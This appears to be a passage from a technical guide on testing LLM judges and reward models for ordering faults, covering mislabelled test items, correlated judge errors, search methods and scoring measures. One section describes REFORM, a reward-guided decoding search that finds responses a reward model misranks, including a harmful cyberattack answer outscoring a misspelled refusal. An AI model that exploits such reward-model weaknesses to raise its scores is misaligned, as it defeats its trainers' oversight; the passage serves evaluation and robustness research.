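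The developers also checked whether the tests could rank 11 judge models by how well they recognise faithful summaries. They compared each judge's pass rate with its performance on FaithBench, a set of summaries that people have labelled for faithfulness. The rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the harness. Most judges had similarly high pass rates on the harness, while pass rates on SANE spanned a range nearly three times as wide.

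This is the best evidence for SANE because the human labels do not depend on either tool. But with only 11 judges, the approximate 95 per cent intervals are wide, running from 0.5 to 0.96 for SANE and from −0.6 to 0.7 for the harness. The comparison also used 165 valid cases from SANE but only 55 from the harness, and covered only one of the five criteria.

The fault counts are weaker evidence. SANE's developers ran the comparison themselves with human review switched off, and used several votes from one model to decide which tests were valid. They also ran each scorer only once per input and counted a family as detecting a fault if a single valid case broke the expected relation. If each case had a 5 per cent chance of doing so through noise alone, a family of ten would have a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40 per cent, chance of being counted. SANE reported faults in 40 per cent of its validated families.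 The tolerance should absorb some of the noise, so those faults were not necessarily noise, but the counts alone cannot rule that out. The comparison left out repeatability tests, which would have measured the noise.

Repeating the scoring would help show which violations recur. Cho and colleagues took 99,099 cases in which a language model had broken an expected relation and ran each nine more times. Only 62 per cent broke the relation in more than half of the ten runs, and 28 per cent broke it in all ten.

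### How bad items distort the result

Even a few pairs in the wrong order can account for most of a good scorer's apparent violations. Suppose the tester has reversed the correct order of 5 per cent of 1,000 pairs, and the scorer ranks 4 per cent of pairs wrongly in both the reversed and the correctly ordered groups. Among the 950 correctly ordered pairs, the scorer makes 38 real errors. Among the 50 reversed pairs, it ranks 48 correctly, and the test counts all 48 as violations. The test therefore reports 86 violations, or 8.6 per cent of pairs, and 56 per cent of these violations come from the reversed pairs.

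In general, if $m$ is the share of reversed pairs and $e$ is the scorer's true error rate, the apparent rate is

$$v = (1-m)e + m(1-e).$$

The problem gets worse as scorers improve. The table keeps $m$ at 5 per cent.

| True error rate | Apparent error rate | Share of violations caused by the test set |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.0% | 17% |
| 4% | 8.6% | 56% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |

A scorer with a 1 per cent error rate is four times as accurate as one with a 4 per cent rate, but the test makes it look only about a third better. A tester who knows $m$ can recover the true rate with

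$$e = \frac{v-m}{1-2m}.$$

This correction is sensitive to small mistakes. If the tester believed that $m$ was 3 per cent, an apparent rate of 8.6 per cent would lead them to estimate the true rate at 6.0 per cent instead of 4 per cent.

A bad-item rate of 5 per cent is realistic. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined seven benchmarks, four of which test reward models and judges. They collected answers from 114 models and flagged 874 items, or 5 per cent of those they could analyse, because stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the label. GPT-5.4 then reviewed the arguments on both sides and rated 81 per cent of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

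In the Chat-Hard part of RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, the worse response is a version of the better one with factual errors added. People had verified these pairs, but the method still flagged 32 per cent of them. RM-Bench also varies the style of the responses, so a short correct answer can be paired with a detailed one that contains an error. Such a pair can be valid for testing a scorer of accuracy but unsuitable for testing a scorer of overall quality.

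Bad items can also make a scorer look better than it is. On preference benchmarks, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78 per cent of the flagged labels, while similar models agreed with about 38 per cent. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers over-optimised for them. The models' answers alone cannot show which explanation is right.

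### Filters that remove the hardest items

One way to remove bad items is to keep only the pairs that a language model puts in the expected order. This is circular if the test is meant to find which pairs language models get wrong, because the filter removes not only pairs whose expected order is wrong but also sound pairs that are too hard for the filtering model.

Suppose all 1,000 pairs are sound, 800 of them easy and 200 hard. The filtering model correctly orders 99 per cent of the easy pairs and 60 per cent of the hard ones, so the tester keeps 792 easy pairs and 120 hard ones. A scorer with the same error rates would fail on 8.8 per cent of the original pairs. On the filtered set, it would fail on 6.1 per cent if its errors are independent of the filtering model's, and on none if it makes exactly the same errors. REFINE's filter could understate failure rates in this way because some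 of its models were also candidate judges.

Real models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine models from seven families with the majority view of 100 people on 1,000 items. Each item asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. A filter based on these models would have discarded all 51 items.

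Using more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ models as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. The correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9 per cent of the time. Some of these items were ambiguous to people too, so the figures may be better on clearer tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

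SANE's three votes come from a single model. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At 0.53, three votes are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, and three votes from one model may be equivalent to even fewer.

However, SANE's panel has an easier task than the scorer. It is given both texts, the recipe and the expected relation, so it only has to confirm the change. This should preserve more of the hard cases than a filter that scores each text without that information. But GPT-5.2 may not classify a subtle insult as toxic even when the recipe points it out, and a scorer with the same weakness would then never be tested on that case.

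Land and Bikel's method can also flag questions that are difficult but correctly labeled. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-validated graduate-level questions. Weaker models apparently guessed at random on these six, while stronger ones tended to choose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore recommend using flags to choose items for review, not to relabel them automatically.

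### Checking a sample by hand

People can estimate how many items are bad without relying on the models' shared errors. Doddapaneni and colleagues checked every altered answer in FBI by hand. When a test set is too large for that, a tester can check samples from three groups: the pairs in the test, the violations it reports, and the items the filter rejected.

The reviewer should see the criterion, the recipe and both texts, but not the scores. SANE's three conditions make good review questions because they distinguish an unsuitable recipe from a badly written case. At least two people should review each item independently, with relevant expertise where the subject requires it. The harness's interface, where reviewers can accept, edit or reject test items, would suit this work.

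Reviewers can estimate $m$, the share of bad pairs, by checking a random sample of all the pairs, but the estimate is not very precise. If they find 10 bad pairs in a sample of 200, the estimate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2.7 to 9.0 per cent. With an apparent error rate of 8.6 per cent, the true error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 6 per cent.

Checking only the violations is often more efficient. In the earlier example, reviewers would need to examine only 86 pairs to separate the 38 real errors from the 48 bad items. They would miss the two reversed pairs that the scorer also got wrong, because the test counts those as correct, but two pairs in 1,000 hardly affect the result.

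If there are too many violations to check them all, the tester should sample violations from each recipe separately. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the recipe and task. Cho and colleagues chose three violations at random from each combination of model, task and recipe, so that recipes with many violations would not dominate the sample. A tester who does this should weight each recipe's result by its number of violations when estimating the overall share of violations that are genuine.

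Rerunning the scorer can't replace this review. In the audit by Cho and colleagues, 46 per cent of the false alarms caused by faulty alterations recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21 per cent of the genuine violations. A badly altered text stays the same in every run, so the false alarm it causes can recur each time.

Reviewers should check a separate sample of the rejected items, since this is the only way to estimate how many hard, valid cases the filter removed. If they find that 30 of 100 rejected pairs are valid, the tester should return those 30 to the test set and report the scorer's results on them separately. A much higher violation rate on the restored pairs than on the rest of the set would mean that the filter had been removing valid pairs that reveal the scorer's errors.

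## Searching for violations

The tests described so far use pairs that the tester prepares before seeing any scores. A fixed set can easily miss rare violations. If a scorer misorders one pair in 1,000, a set of 200 random pairs has an 82 per cent chance of containing no violation. A fixed set also covers only the faults someone thought to include. A search uses the scores so far to decide what to try next, so it can concentrate where violations seem likely, as the genetic search of chess positions did.

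### Verification-based testing

Sharma and Wehrheim developed verification-based testing for tables of features. The tester can query the model but can't see its rules, so the method builds a simpler model with visible rules and looks for violations in that one first.

1. The tester generates random inputs, adds some training data, and records the model's prediction for each input.
2. A learning algorithm fits a decision tree to those predictions.
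3. The tester translates the tree into logical formulas and gives them to Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. In the bank example, the conditions are that two applicants have the same income, the second has at least as long a contract, and the tree assigns the second a smaller loan.
4. The tester asks the solver for more pairs like the first. One way is to forbid a value it has already used, so that a contract of 9 becomes 8 and then 7. Another is to reverse a condition on the path through the tree, which leads the solver to a different branch.
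5. The tester runs these candidate pairs on the real model. If one breaks the order there too, it is a genuine violation and the search ends.
6. Otherwise, the tester adds the inputs that the tree predicted wrongly to the data, with the real model's predictions, and fits a new tree.

The search stops after about 1,000 pairs, or when the solver finds no new candidates. Because step 5 uses the real model, an inaccurate tree can waste time or miss violations, but it can't produce false violations.

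Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine kinds of classifier on ten data sets and compared their method with adaptive random testing and property-based testing, each limited to 1,000 tests. Adaptive random testing chooses each new pair to be as different as possible from the earlier ones. Property-based testing uses a standard software tool to generate random inputs that meet a stated condition. The table shows the number of models in which each method found a violation.

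| Models tested | Verification-based | Adaptive random | Property-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 68 | 58 | 42 |
| 10 neural networks | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 LightGBM models | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The benefit of a search is clearest for the LightGBM models, which Sharma and Wehrheim trained with a setting meant to guarantee monotonicity. The few violations that remained were too rare for either random method to find.

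However, the random methods found violations in nine models where verification-based testing found none. All nine came from two data sets on which the models had low accuracy, and the trees seem to have approximated those models poorly. For seven of the 90 models, the first tree was already monotone, so the solver's search stopped without testing any pairs and gave almost no information about those models.

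*MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) later presented a tool that tests learned models against requirements the user specifies. But the approach doesn't carry over directly to free text. Z3 worked with whole and real numbers in these experiments, and "the same answer with one more error" is not a condition on numbers. A tester could describe each response by features such as its length and number of errors, but the solver would then return a list of feature values, and someone would still have to write a response to match. The score might also depend on wording that the features leave out, and the tree would then imitate the scorer badly.

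### Letting the reward model guide the search

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses a method called REFORM to search for violations in text. As a language model writes a response, the reward model's score influences the choice of each token. The aim is a good response with a low score or a bad response with a high one.

REFORM starts from a preference pair in the training data, with preferred response $y_+$ and rejected response $y_-$. A new good response $y'_+$ counts as a failure if it scores below the rejected one, and a new bad response $y'_-$ counts as a failure if it scores above the preferred one:

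$$r(x,y'_+) < r(x,y_-) \quad\text{or}\quad r(x,y_+) < r(x,y'_-).$$

The search has to change the score without changing whether the response is good or bad. This is difficult because the easiest way to get a low score from a sound reward model is to write a bad response. REFORM therefore uses a different writer for each class. A language model trained on the preference data writes the good responses, and one trained on the same data with the labels swapped writes the bad ones. At each step, REFORM considers only the writer's five most probable next tokens. For a good response, it picks the token $v$ that minimises

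$$r(x,[y_{<i},v]) - \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $\pi$ is the writer's probability for the token, and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. For a bad response, it maximises the reward plus the fluency term. The formula above follows the workshop version of Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. The preprint has a plus sign in place of the minus, which would favour improbable tokens and is probably a misprint.

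In one example, for a prompt about how to launch a cyberattack on a financial institution, REFORM produced a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals. The refusal scored −1.2, while a response that described methods of attack scored 2.1. This is a serious inversion if the criterion is harmlessness. If the criterion is overall quality, it is less clear which response should score higher in milder cases, such as a garbled refusal to suggest a shampoo prank.

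Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rate whether the new responses stayed in their intended class. They did not collect human labels for the responses they then used in training. This is a weakness because a search for failures also picks up responses that are in the wrong class. If a supposedly good response is harmful, a sound reward model will give it a low score, and REFORM will wrongly record a failure. Human review of the violations is therefore even more important after a search than after an ordinary test.

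REFORM found failures that simpler methods missed. Random edits and prompts based on a list of likely attributes produced bad responses with high scores, but few good responses with low scores. REFORM also exposed a weakness involving other languages in a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 14B, which it did not find in one built on Mistral 7B. Nobody had to suspect this weakness in advance. But REFORM doesn't identify the cause of a failure, so the tester still needs pairs that differ in one respect. For the cyberattack refusal, the tester could correct only the capitals and see whether the score recovers.

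### Training on the failures

Pathmanathan and Huang used the failures to improve the reward model. They selected the 5 per cent of training pairs with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training most. They generated a good and a bad variant for each, put the failures into new, correctly ordered pairs, and retrained the reward model from scratch on the old and new data.

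REFORM increased the Anthropic Helpful-Harmless data from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, and the PKU BeaverTails data from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are 10 per cent, or two new pairs for each selected pair. This ratio is odd because REFORM is supposed to discard variants that the reward model already ranks correctly, and the paper acknowledges that the search did not always succeed for bad responses.

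The retrained models were more robust on average when Llama 3 70B altered the test responses by adding padding or by repeating or misspelling harmful words, but they did slightly worse when it capitalised those words. The workshop version reports an average improvement of 35 to 45 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell slightly, from 63.28 to 62.69 per cent on the Anthropic data and from 68.75 to 67.01 per cent on BeaverTails. Each set had 512 test pairs, so accuracy fell by about three pairs on the first and nine on the second.

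Retraining on all the data was essential. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead continued training the existing BeaverTails model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.51 per cent, barely better than guessing. The original models were weak, mispredicting about a third of human preferences. A search would probably find fewer failures in a stronger reward model, so these results don't show how well REFORM would work on one.

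### What property testing can say about finding nothing

A search may find no violations only because it tested the wrong inputs. Researchers in property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, study how many queries a tester needs before finding no violations is evidence that a function is close to monotone.

The standard setting in monotonicity testing corresponds to a judge that passes or fails an answer made of $d$ statements, each right or wrong. There are $2^d$ versions of the answer. The judge is monotone if correcting a statement never turns a pass into a fail. It is $\epsilon$-far from monotone if making it monotone would require changing at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of its $2^d$ verdicts. In *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) require a tester to accept every monotone function, and reject every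 $\epsilon$-far function, with probability at least 2/3. The tester may accept or reject functions that are neither monotone nor $\epsilon$-far from monotone.

This distance differs from the share of violating pairs. Suppose an answer has three statements, and the judge passes it only when exactly two are right. Changing one of the judge's eight verdicts, so that the fully correct answer passes, would make the judge monotone, so its distance from monotone is 1/8. But 3 of the 12 pairs that differ by one statement (25 per cent) are violations.

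*New algorithms and lower bounds for monotonicity testing* (Chen, Servedio and Tan, 2018) describes a simple "edge tester". The tester picks a random edge, which is a pair of versions that differ in one statement. It queries the judge on both versions and rejects the judge if correcting the statement turns a pass into a fail. It needs at most on the order of $d/\epsilon$ queries.

The number of queries grows with $d$ because all the violations may involve the same statement. For example, a judge might ignore 19 of 20 statements and pass the answer only if the remaining one is wrong. Half of its verdicts would have to change to make it monotone, yet only one edge in 20 is a violation. A test of 20 random edges would miss the problem 36 per cent of the time, and a test of 60 would miss it 5 per cent.

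Testers can use fewer queries by comparing versions that differ in several statements. The best known method needs about $\sqrt{d}/\epsilon^2$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the 2025 paper proves that no method can improve much on the $\sqrt{d}$. This reduction applies to pass-or-fail verdicts. For functions that return whole numbers, Chen, Servedio and Tan cite results showing that about $d \log m$ queries are necessary and sufficient, where $m$ is the number of levels each input can take. So testers shouldn't expect the same reduction with a reward model.

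None of these bounds applies directly to text. They treat every version as equally likely, so a typical answer with 20 statements would have about ten errors, and few real answers have that many. They also require a complete list of the statements that can be wrong and the ability to query any combination of errors, but a written answer can contain faults that nobody listed, and one fault can remove or contradict another. The theory also assumes that the order is always correct and that the function always returns the same value for the same input, but orders on text have exceptions and LLM judges vary between runs.

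### A bound from random sampling

A random sample gives a simpler guarantee that does apply to text. Suppose the tester draws $n$ independent pairs from some population, and the scorer violates the order in a fraction $p$ of that population. The chance of seeing no violation is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. If the tester finds no violations in 300 pairs, the violation rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Getting the bound down to 0.01 per cent would take 30,000 pairs without a violation. If the sample does contain violations, the tester needs a confidence interval for the rate instead.

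The pairs have to be independent. Ten faulty versions of the same base item are likely to succeed or fail together, so 30 base items with ten faults each are not 300 independent pairs. A cautious tester would pick one fault at random for each base item and set $n$ to 30, which gives a bound of about 10 per cent.

The bound also covers only the population that the tester sampled. A bound computed from three hundred pairs with wrong years doesn't cover wrong names, and one computed from short factual answers doesn't cover essays. The bound doesn't apply if the developers have already used the same pairs to tune the scorer.

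### Violation rates from a search

The violation rate in a search depends on how the search chooses its pairs, so it does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. A search might find 200 violations in 500 pairs, a rate of 40 per cent, when the rate among ordinary pairs could be 0.1 per cent. When Sharma and Wehrheim let their search continue past the first violation, the share of test pairs that violated monotonicity changed with the way the solver generated candidates, even for the same models.

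The $3/n$ bound doesn't apply to an unsuccessful search either, because each pair depends on the results of earlier ones. The tester can check whether the search works by running it on a scorer with a known defect, such as a reward model trained to reward one kind of error. If the search can't find that defect within its budget, its failure to find other defects is only weak evidence that there are none. A report of any search should state how many queries the search made and when it stopped.

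Reinforcement learning is itself a search for high scores, so training complicates the distinction between violation rates found by searching and those found in ordinary samples. A language model may learn to produce responses that were too rare to appear in the tester's original sample. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that the usual limits on how far training can move a model from its starting point keep it away from strange responses that the starting model would not write. That may be right for mild training, but a tester can check by drawing new samples during training.

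When a search finds a new kind of violation, the tester can build more pairs of the same kind and measure how often the reward model fails on them. For the misspelled refusal, the tester would draw a few hundred harmful prompts at random, pair a misspelled refusal with a harmful response to each, and count how often the reward model scores the harmful response higher. A separate sample of real outputs would show how often misspelled refusals occur.

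## Scoring the results

Suppose a judge scores four versions of an answer, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors, at 8, 8, 5 and 6 out of 10. It ties the first two versions and reverses the last two, but orders the other four pairs correctly. The judge is right on 67 per cent of the six pairs if a tie counts as wrong, and on 83 per cent if a tie counts as right. It fails if the measure requires every pair to be in order. Because the result depends on the measure, the tester has to choose the measure before the run.

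### Measures for a graded series

The four versions form six pairs. The judge orders four pairs correctly, ties one and inverts one. Strict pair agreement counts the tie as a failure and gives 4/6. Weak pair agreement accepts the tie and gives 5/6. REFINE's alignment score is strict agreement averaged over inputs.

A tester can also check whether the whole series is in order, and this one is not. This measure suits a scorer that must never reverse a step, but it depends heavily on the length of the series. A judge that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass 73 per cent of three-step series and 35 per cent of ten-step series.

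Kendall's tau compares correct pairs with inverted ones. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, list six existing versions that differ mainly in how they treat ties. The version they call $\tau_b$ is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}},$$

where $C$ is the number of correctly ordered pairs, $D$ the number of inverted pairs, $T_h$ the number tied only in the reference order, and $T_m$ the number tied only in the scores. Here $\tau_b = (4-1)/\sqrt{5 \times 6} = 0.55$. Spearman's correlation is 0.74. Both are signed so that 1 means perfect order. They are not interchangeable: swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect series of four gives 0.67 by Kendall's measure and 0.80 by Spearman's.

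All these measures ignore the size of a reversal. An isotonic fit takes it into account by finding the closest scores that never rise as errors increase. For a series $s_1, \dots, s_n$, ordered from best to worst, the distance is

$$d = \min_{z_1 \ge z_2 \ge \dots \ge z_n} \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - z_i)^2}.$$

To find the fit, the tester replaces two neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order with their average, and averages in further neighbours if the result is still out of order. In the example, 5 and 6 both become 5.5, so the nearest non-increasing scores are 8, 8, 5.5 and 5.5, which are 0.35 points from the original series. The table compares this series with one that has a larger reversal and one from a judge that always returns 7.

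| Measure | 8, 8, 5, 6 | 8, 8, 2, 6 | 7, 7, 7, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pair agreement | 4/6 | 4/6 | 0/6 |
| Weak pair agreement | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| Whole series, strict | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Whole series, weak | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Kendall's $\tau_b$ | 0.55 | 0.55 | Undefined |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.74 | 0.74 | Undefined |
| Nearest non-increasing scores | 8, 8, 5.5, 5.5 | 8, 8, 4, 4 | 7, 7, 7, 7 |
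| Isotonic distance | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0 |

Only the isotonic distance distinguishes the small reversal from the large one, but it also gives the constant judge a perfect result, so it should be used with a strict measure. For a reward model, whose scale is arbitrary, the tester should divide the distance by the standard deviation of the model's scores on ordinary responses.

The undefined correlations can distort an average. Deutsch and colleagues note that researchers usually drop such cases, so a metric can get a higher average by giving tied scores to difficult texts. When they sorted the scores of Metric-X, a translation metric, into a few equal-width buckets, its average $\tau_b$ rose substantially. The scores for many difficult sentences had become constant, which excluded those sentences from the average. Likewise, a scorer that ordered five series perfectly and gave constant scores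 on five others would average 1.0 if the tester dropped the constant series and 0.5 if the tester counted them as zero. Counting them as zero is better here because the versions in a graded series differ in quality.

### Strict and weak comparison

Weak agreement rewards a scorer for giving different outputs the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in 12 judges, using 5,000 prompts that each had a preferred and a rejected response. The judges scored every response separately, once on a five-point scale and once on a ten-point scale. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each outcome for two of the judges.

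| Judge | Scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

On the five-point scale, InternLM's weak agreement, which counts ties as agreement, is 85.9 per cent, although it put only one pair in six in the right order. The ten-point scale removed about half of its ties, and those pairs split almost evenly between the right and wrong order, as would happen if the judge were guessing. With Llama, about 70 per cent of the pairs that were no longer tied went in the right order. All 12 judges had higher strict agreement and lower weak agreement on the ten-point scale, so a developer who used weak agreement to choose a scale would have picked the five-point one every time. These results treat GPT-4's preferences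 as the right order, and those are less reliable than the order of a built pair.

Changing the prompt can have the same effect. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B response pairs from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, first with a neutral prompt and then with a stricter one. With the stricter prompt, wrong choices fell from 35 to 16 out of 204, but ties rose from 1 to 67. Weak agreement therefore rose from 83 to 92 per cent, while strict agreement fell from 82 to 59 per cent.

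Ties are acceptable when the scale has too few grades to separate every version. A judge that can only pass or fail an answer has to tie at least two of the six pairs in a series of four versions, so its best possible strict agreement is 4/6, the same as in the worked example. With three grades and six versions, a perfect judge can separate at most 12 of the 15 pairs. The tester should report strict agreement next to this maximum. A tie is also correct if the rubric puts both versions in one grade, for example by defining the top grade as "no more than one minor error". The worked example has ten grades for four versions, so the tie at 8 counts as a failure unless the rubric excuses it.

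A judge may separate two versions internally but print the same number for both. Girrbach and colleagues recover this information by weighting each grade by the probability the model assigns to it:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} i \, p(i).$$

If a judge gives one version an 8 with probability 0.7 and a 9 with probability 0.3, its weighted score is 8.3. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted score is 8.1, although 8 is the most probable grade in both cases. Weighted scoring and a related method raised average accuracy on preference pairs by up to 5 percentage points over ordinary ten-point scores with ties broken at random. The tester should use weighted scores only if the deployed system does too, because otherwise the test measures a different scorer from the one deployed.

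### Noise and tolerance

A judge that samples its output can give the same text different scores. Girrbach and colleagues ran each judge ten times per response, and even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. A single inversion may therefore be due to sampling. It is a stable fault if the worse version still scores higher on average over many calls.

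Averaging repeated calls makes inversions caused by noise rarer, but makes those caused by a stable fault in the scorer more frequent. Suppose the better version's true average score is 0.5 points above the worse one's, and each call has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two single calls has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, so the worse version scores higher about 24 per cent of the time. Averaging four calls for each version halves that standard deviation and reduces the inversion rate to about 8 per cent. If the scorer instead rates the worse version 0.5 points higher on average, single calls invert 76 per cent of the time and means of four calls 92 per cent.

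The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the size of reversal that the tester attributes to noise. If two versions deserve the same score and the tester averages $k$ calls for each, setting

$$\varepsilon = 1.64\,\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$$

limits false alarms to about 5 per cent. The table applies this to the example.

| Calls per version | Chance inversions when the better version is 0.5 ahead | Tolerance | Share of stable 0.5-point faults that exceed the tolerance |
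|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.16 | 17% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.58 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 0.29 | 88% |

In the worked series, the version with three errors scores 1 point more than the version with two. If the scores come from single calls, the reversal is within the tolerance of 1.16 and could be noise. If they are means of four calls, it exceeds the tolerance of 0.58 and counts as an inversion. The tester should therefore classify each pair as clearly right, clearly wrong, or too close to call. Counting close pairs as passes would make it easier for an erratic judge to pass, because its noisy scores widen the tolerance.

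To estimate $\sigma$, the tester scores each output in a sample several times under the exact settings of the test. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used 200 items per task and ten calls per item. The 95 per cent intervals for its average scores were narrow, at 0.009 to 0.021, but about as large as the typical difference between models at neighbouring ranks. Even slight noise can therefore affect comparisons between close scores, and pairs that differ by one fault usually have close scores.

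The formula is only approximate for a judge that returns whole numbers. A simple alternative is to take pairs of calls on the same text, calculate the difference in score for each pair, and set the tolerance at the value that only 5 per cent of the differences exceed. If the test averages four calls, each difference should be between two four-call averages. Noise can also vary with the score, so the sample should include poor outputs as well as good ones.

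The tolerance should not depend on the scorer's test results. Deutsch and colleagues propose "tie calibration", which treats close metric scores as ties, using the tolerance that best matches human ratings. This is fair for translation, where many outputs are equally good. In a monotonicity test with weak comparison, which counts ties as passes, the same procedure would choose a tolerance large enough to make every pair a tie.

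### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging removes only the errors that change from call to call. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) notes that a preference for whichever answer comes first can remain after any number of repeated trials. The tester has to swap the order of the answers to remove it.

The clearest evidence comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring. Twelve LLM judges scored Portuguese essays written as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Eleven of them also scored English essays from a public collection; the twelfth had become unavailable. The judges scored each of the 2,377 essays at least three times. Nine judges met the audit's standard for a reproducible score with one call, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge's error was larger than the typical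 difference between two trained human raters.

The audit's breakdown of the Portuguese scores explains this. Excluding real differences between essays and prompts, about 42 per cent of the variance came from some judges being harsher than others, 36 per cent from particular judges scoring particular essays unusually high or low, and 19 per cent from variation between repeated calls. Averaging repeated calls reduces only the last of these, and Sunkavalli concludes that replication makes a score more precise without removing its bias.

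A judge's harshness matters less in a monotonicity test than in grading, because the same judge scores both versions and a constant offset cancels out. A consistent bias for or against particular texts does not cancel out, and it could reverse the order of a pair's scores on every run. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this, because it makes the scores more consistent but not more correct. In the audit, it removed between 38 and 100 per cent of the variation between calls, depending on the judge.

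The audit also found that scores changed whenever a newer model version replaced an older one. The largest shift was 133 points on a scale of 1,000, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. If a tester scored the base items with the old version and the faulty copies with the new, harsher one, the judge would appear to detect every fault. The same model version therefore needs to score both items in a pair at about the same time. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays after each update detected four of the five shifts with a probability of at least 86 per cent. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

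### Identical copies

A pairwise judge gives no point scores from which to set a tolerance, so the tester can give it pairs of identical texts and count how often it fails to call them equal. Usami and colleagues call a preference between identical texts "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in darkness. For each of 102 prompts, they paired the preferred answer with a copy of itself and with a rejected answer of similar length.

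Each judge had to pass two tests, with thresholds fixed in advance. The data had to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the judge favoured one of two identical copies less than 5 per cent of the time and that it chose the preferred answer over the rejected one at least 75 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B never favoured one identical copy over the other under either prompt, but both failed the second test under the stricter prompt. A judge that always answered "equal" would also pass the first test and fail the second, so the identical-copy test should be used alongside a test on pairs of different answers.

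The identical answers used to measure false preferences should be ordinary text. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B called all 40 pairs of identical answers equal but chose a winner in all 80 pairs of empty or blank answers. The pooled false-preference rate was 67 per cent, which does not show how the judge treats real answers.

When a scorer returns a number, the tester can submit the same text under two item labels and compare the scores. If a deterministic reward model scores the two copies differently, the code that runs it probably has a bug.

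### Intervals and many fault types

Suppose a test uses 100 base items with ten faulty copies of each, and finds 50 violations in the 1,000 pairs. Treating the pairs as independent gives a violation rate of 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3.8 to 6.5 per cent. But if all 50 violations come from just five of the 100 base items, that interval is far too narrow.

A bootstrap that resamples base items corrects this. The tester draws 100 base items at random with replacement, keeps all ten pairs for each item drawn, and calculates the violation rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the rates forms the interval, which here runs from about 1 to 10 per cent. Sunkavalli resampled whole essays in the same way. To compare two scorers, the tester should draw the same base items for both and calculate the difference between their violation rates in each repetition.

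The bootstrap fails when the scorer makes no errors, because every resample then has no errors either. One of the judges that Usami and colleagues tested on code made no errors, and its bootstrap interval ran from 100 to 100 per cent. In this case the tester should use the exact bound from the section on searching, with one pair per base item. If a scorer shows no false preferences in 102 pairs, its true rate of false preferences could still be as high as 2.9 per cent.

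An overall rate can also hide a failure on one kind of item. In a larger study by Usami and colleagues, a judge with the stricter prompt agreed with the benchmark's labels in 80 per cent of comparisons and passed both thresholds. On prompts that tested precise instruction following, it agreed in only 58 of 154 comparisons, or 38 per cent. Testers therefore need results for each fault type, but checking more types makes a false alarm more likely. If a tester runs 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, one for each fault type, and the scorer has no defect in any of them, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one test will wrongly indicate a defect.

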